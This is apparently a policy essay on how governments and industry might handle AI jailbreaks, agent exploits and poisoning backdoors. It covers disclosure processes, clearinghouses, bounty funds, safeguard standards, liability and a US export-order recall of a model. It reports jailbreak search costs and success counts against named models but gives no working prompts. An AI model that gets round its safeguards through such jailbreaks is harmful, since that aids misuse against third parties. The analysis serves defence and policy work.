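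Guidelines for companies followed on November 11, 2026. They ask firms that develop, sell or finance commercial hacking tools to vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. In *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, Martin (2026) reports that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, among them the US, Germany, Italy and Japan. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, so any pressure has to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

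The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that any signatory of the states' code had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies or their infrastructure remained in seven of the signatory states, including the US, France and Germany. The Accord has a reason to demand more from states, because it represents technology companies and spyware attacks their products. But Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher at a German policy institute, also expects the difficulty to persist, and told Panagiotopoulos that governments with weaker intelligence services are unlikely to accept any way of holding them to account.

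Israel and India, where important sellers are based, have not joined. In *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, Recorded Future expects the industry to split as signatories commit to buying only from companies that demonstrate responsible use. Lawfare, a website on law and security, questions whether government action can reshape the legal market without driving it underground. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that human rights groups wanted more than voluntary guidance and asked for mandatory kill switches, binding conditions on government purchases and remedies for victims.

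The Pall Mall Process depends on governments' power as customers, but no government is known to buy jailbreaks, so there are no known purchases to stop. The process could matter more for agent exploits, because a contractor that added one to a spyware product would be selling the kind of tool the guidelines describe. AI was a main topic at the November meetings, but any extension of the process to AI could hurt testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* warns that references to "researcher controls" could lead to restrictive licensing.

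### Governments that keep flaws

Governments also hold flaws, and the US has a formal procedure for deciding which ones to keep secret. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an agency that learns of a zero-day submits it to a board of officials from several agencies. They weigh its value for spying and policing against the danger to everyone who uses the product. The White House published the rules in 2017. In 2023, the first year for which the government released figures, it disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had been through the process in earlier years, but it did not say how many it kept.

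The danger of keeping flaws secret became obvious in 2017. The National Security Agency had used a serious Windows flaw for years and told Microsoft about it only after losing control of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

The process also has a loophole for purchases. In 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method it had bought for opening a locked iPhone, because it had paid to use the method without acquiring the technical details. Brokers gain from this, since an agency that buys only the use of an exploit has no technical details to disclose and must return to the seller for the next one.

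Few other countries have been as open. Britain later published its own process, but shortly before it did, only a few countries had acknowledged having one, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*.

Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, and has barred researchers from giving undisclosed flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported Log4Shell to the American foundation that maintained the affected software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months for not reporting the flaw to it promptly. The rules let the state obtain flaws without having to outbid anyone.

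American law imposes no comparable duty on agencies that hold jailbreaks or on developers that learn of them. The June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) created a clearinghouse, but only for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse works voluntarily with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and confirm flaws and coordinate patches.

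The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect the data. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The National Security Agency helped form it, and the order sets no limit on what intelligence agencies may do with the flaws they learn about. Companies may hesitate to take part because they remember WannaCry, which spread using an exploit leaked from the NSA.

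Anthropic has promised to take part and, separately, to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. These promises apply only to Anthropic. China comes closer to requiring such reports by law. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots there have had to stop illegal output when they discover it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rule covers politically forbidden content as well as dangerous instructions.

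An equities process for jailbreaks would be easier to justify than the one for zero-days, because governments have less to lose by disclosing. Their own testers can often find another jailbreak within hours, and an agency that uses one on a foreign company's model exposes its requests to that company. Agent exploits probably fall under the existing American process, as flaws in software. A backdoor planted by poisoning would be the hardest case, because outsiders are very unlikely to guess its trigger, so the agency that planted it would be strongly tempted to keep it secret.

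### Helping finders report

Legal protection is a cheap way to encourage people to report software flaws. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main US hacking law.

That policy is less helpful to people who test AI models than it seems, because their main risk is losing their accounts rather than being prosecuted. A jailbreak violates the developer's terms of use, and the developer can close the tester's account without going to court. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because their difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans rather than that law. Another round of exemptions is under way, and *Policy Pulse* lists September 28, 2026, as the deadline for comments on renewing existing ones. The June executive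 order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but adds no protection for testers.

Developers could promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for such protection on behalf of 34 researchers from law, security and machine learning. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI includes a promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. Anyone caught seeking a weapon recipe could claim to be a researcher, but a developer can reduce that problem by protecting only people who report quickly and don't spread the harmful answers. Poisoning needs a stricter rule, because material a tester plants on the public web may end up in models that other people use.

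Protected testers still need somewhere to send their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year, verify who submits them and grade them on a common scale. It would warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, allow a limited period for repairs, and then let the finder publish and collect a developer-funded bounty. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

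The precedent for coordinated jailbreak reporting is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed flaw reports between researchers and software vendors since 1988. FAR.AI's experiment shows why the same arrangement would help with jailbreaks. At least 116 of its tester's combinations worked on both Grok and Gemini, so reporting one to a single company would have left the other's model exposed.

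Part of the infrastructure for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws already exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free system for sending one report about an AI flaw to everyone who needs it. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audits 12 existing reporting systems and finds that people often don't know where to send a report and that recipients rarely pass it on. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to the platform of a coordination center, whose staff review the reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when warranted. At its launch on July 1, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

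A clearinghouse can't make a developer fix anything, and SpaceXAI, which ignored Barton-Cooper's email, could ignore a clearinghouse too. Publishing repair times would at least let customers and regulators see which developers fix the flaws reported to them. A central store of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves, so the clearinghouse could keep full prompts only until developers had fixed the flaws they exploit.

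### A public fund for jailbreaks

A public fund that bought up universal jailbreaks, as Geer proposed for zero-days, would be affordable. If it covered six developers, each with four important releases a year, and bought up to three techniques per release in biology and three in cyberattacks, it would make at most 144 purchases a year. At OpenAI's top reward of $50,000 each, these would cost $7.2 million, less than a third of the $25 million that the US reportedly spent on exploits in 2013. At ten times that price, they would cost $72 million.

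The fund can stay within its budget only if it pays for techniques rather than individual prompts. FAR.AI's tester produced 616 universal results on two models from 500 combinations. If the fund paid $50,000 for each, it would owe that tester $30.8 million. Even a $250 reward could let people profit from automated searches, because software found jailbreaks of Grok for about $58 each.

Outbidding criminals would be easy, since none of the evidence from underground forums shows anyone paying thousands of dollars for a jailbreak. But the fund can't buy exclusivity. The seller still knows the jailbreak, so the purchase achieves nothing unless the developer blocks it. The fund should therefore buy only jailbreaks for models whose developers have agreed to respond by a deadline, which would leave out the companies with the weakest safeguards.

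Salaried testers might also be better value. At the labour rate of $575 a day used earlier, $7.2 million would pay for about 12,500 days of testing, or 50 testers for a year. The UK AI Security Institute's experts often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak. A fund makes most sense to supplement salaried testers' work by paying outsiders for techniques they have missed.

Taxpayers could reasonably object to paying to repair the products of rich companies. Charging each developer for the jailbreaks of its own models would address that objection and give careless developers a reason to improve. If jailbreaks turn out to be very numerous, the fund would never exhaust the supply, but it could still delay misuse of the most dangerous models.

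### Safeguard standards and duties to report

No law sets a minimum cost for jailbreaking a model, but a regulator could set one using FAR.AI's method. The rule could require that a standard search cost at least $10,000 to find a universal cyber jailbreak. In July 2026, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed that test, while Grok 4.5 ($206) and Gemini 3.1 Pro ($581) would have failed. All four would have passed the same test for biology jailbreaks.

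A successful standard would reduce the number of jailbreaks and raise the price of the rest, because buyers could no longer turn to weakly guarded hosted models. It could help create a market for expensive jailbreaks, which hardly exists today, but that would still be an improvement if far fewer people could afford a jailbreak.

Standards also have drawbacks. A developer could tune its safeguards to the official test and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Ordinary users would get more refusals, as they did when Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's classifier. Open-weight models, the main remaining substitute, could not meet the standard, so the rule would either exempt or ban them.

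Existing laws stop short of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires reports within 72 hours and is the first in the US to mandate outside audits. New York's law, which also sets a 72-hour limit, takes effect in January 2027.

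The EU and California both define a reportable incident mostly in terms of harm that has already happened, so a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody misuses would usually not count. These laws do little to shorten the time a jailbreak works before it causes damage, which is the period a seller cares about. A duty to report confirmed universal jailbreaks within days, and to fix them within a set time, would shorten that period. But a fixed deadline could also push a developer into a crude fix that blocks a lot of harmless work.

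The EU has gone further for software. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. They must provide details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The Act probably covers coding agents that people install on their computers, so it may already apply to some agent exploits. Before the law passed, security experts objected that it would give governments lists of unpatched flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal.

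National rules in the US remain voluntary. Under the June order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other partners, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. In October 2026, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Congress could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan draft from June would temporarily override some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

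### Liability and identity checks

Software companies have mostly avoided paying for the damage that attackers do through flaws in their products, because their licences disclaim responsibility. If AI developers had to pay for the damage done through jailbreaks, they would have a reason to offer larger bounties for them. For example, if one universal jailbreak in a thousand led to $100 million of damage for which the developer was liable, each one would cost the developer $100,000 on average, which is more than a $50,000 bounty.

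Liability can also discourage developers from documenting their own flaws, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn. A law could reduce this effect by partly shielding developers from liability if they accept reports of flaws and fix those flaws quickly. OpenAI initially supported a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm from the most advanced models. Anthropic opposed it, and OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism.

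Europe is moving the other way. From December 9, 2026, new liability rules there will treat software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can't escape liability merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage. An injured person must still show that the product was defective, which will be much easier when a hijacked assistant deleted its owner's files than when a chatbot helped a criminal attack a stranger.

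Identity checks can raise an attacker's costs. An attacker might lose about 50 accounts while searching for a jailbreak, and those accounts now cost about $200 in total. If checks raised the price of a usable account to $100, the same search would cost $5,000. Stolen accounts limit this effect, because a thief who copies a session token gets into an account whose owner has already passed the check. Honest users would also lose privacy, and people without accepted documents would lose access.

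The US already requires some checks further up the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, to keep companies in China and certain other countries from using advanced American chips to train models. These checks would not affect a criminal with one chatbot subscription. Checks limited to the most dangerous abilities, as in the developers' approved-access programmes for cyber defenders, burden ordinary users less than checking everyone.

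### Recall by export order

According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order that took Fable 5 offline was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

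Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter had a sound legal basis. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied the order to all foreigners. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export only if the exporter "releases" the technology. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's parameters or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

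The government's best reply is that foreign companies can train their own models on many of a model's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The *Review* finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat ordinary compiled programs as released technology even though experts can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Another theory is that individual answers could count as controlled technology, but the letter targeted the models themselves. A rule putting model parameters on the control list would have provided a clearer basis, but the administration had abandoned it in May 2025.

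In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for the order. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believed that a jailbreak gave foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the details later. A legal technology company sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may not rule on the question.

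The order did change Anthropic's behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government in exchange for the order's removal. Officials pressured one developer into accepting some commitments that no federal law requires of all developers.

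Users bore much of the burden, including Americans who were using the model for defence. Businesses had to find every internal tool that called Fable 5, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to work out which of their staff were foreign nationals. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order prevented almost no harm. The threat of another sudden recall also makes a jailbreak more useful to an extortionist or a short seller.

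Recall suits some flaws better than others. Developers can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For a hosted model with a backdoor, recall may be the only quick remedy, because retraining may take months. For an agent exploit, the developer can often switch off one dangerous function and leave the rest running.

The EU has a firmer legal basis for recalls because the AI Act sets out a procedure for the Commission to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The US could pass a similar law that ties recalls to a severity scale, requires published reasons and sets a time limit. Anthropic's draft scale gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools can do. If independent testers had confirmed Anthropic's results in June, such a rule would have kept Fable 5 online.
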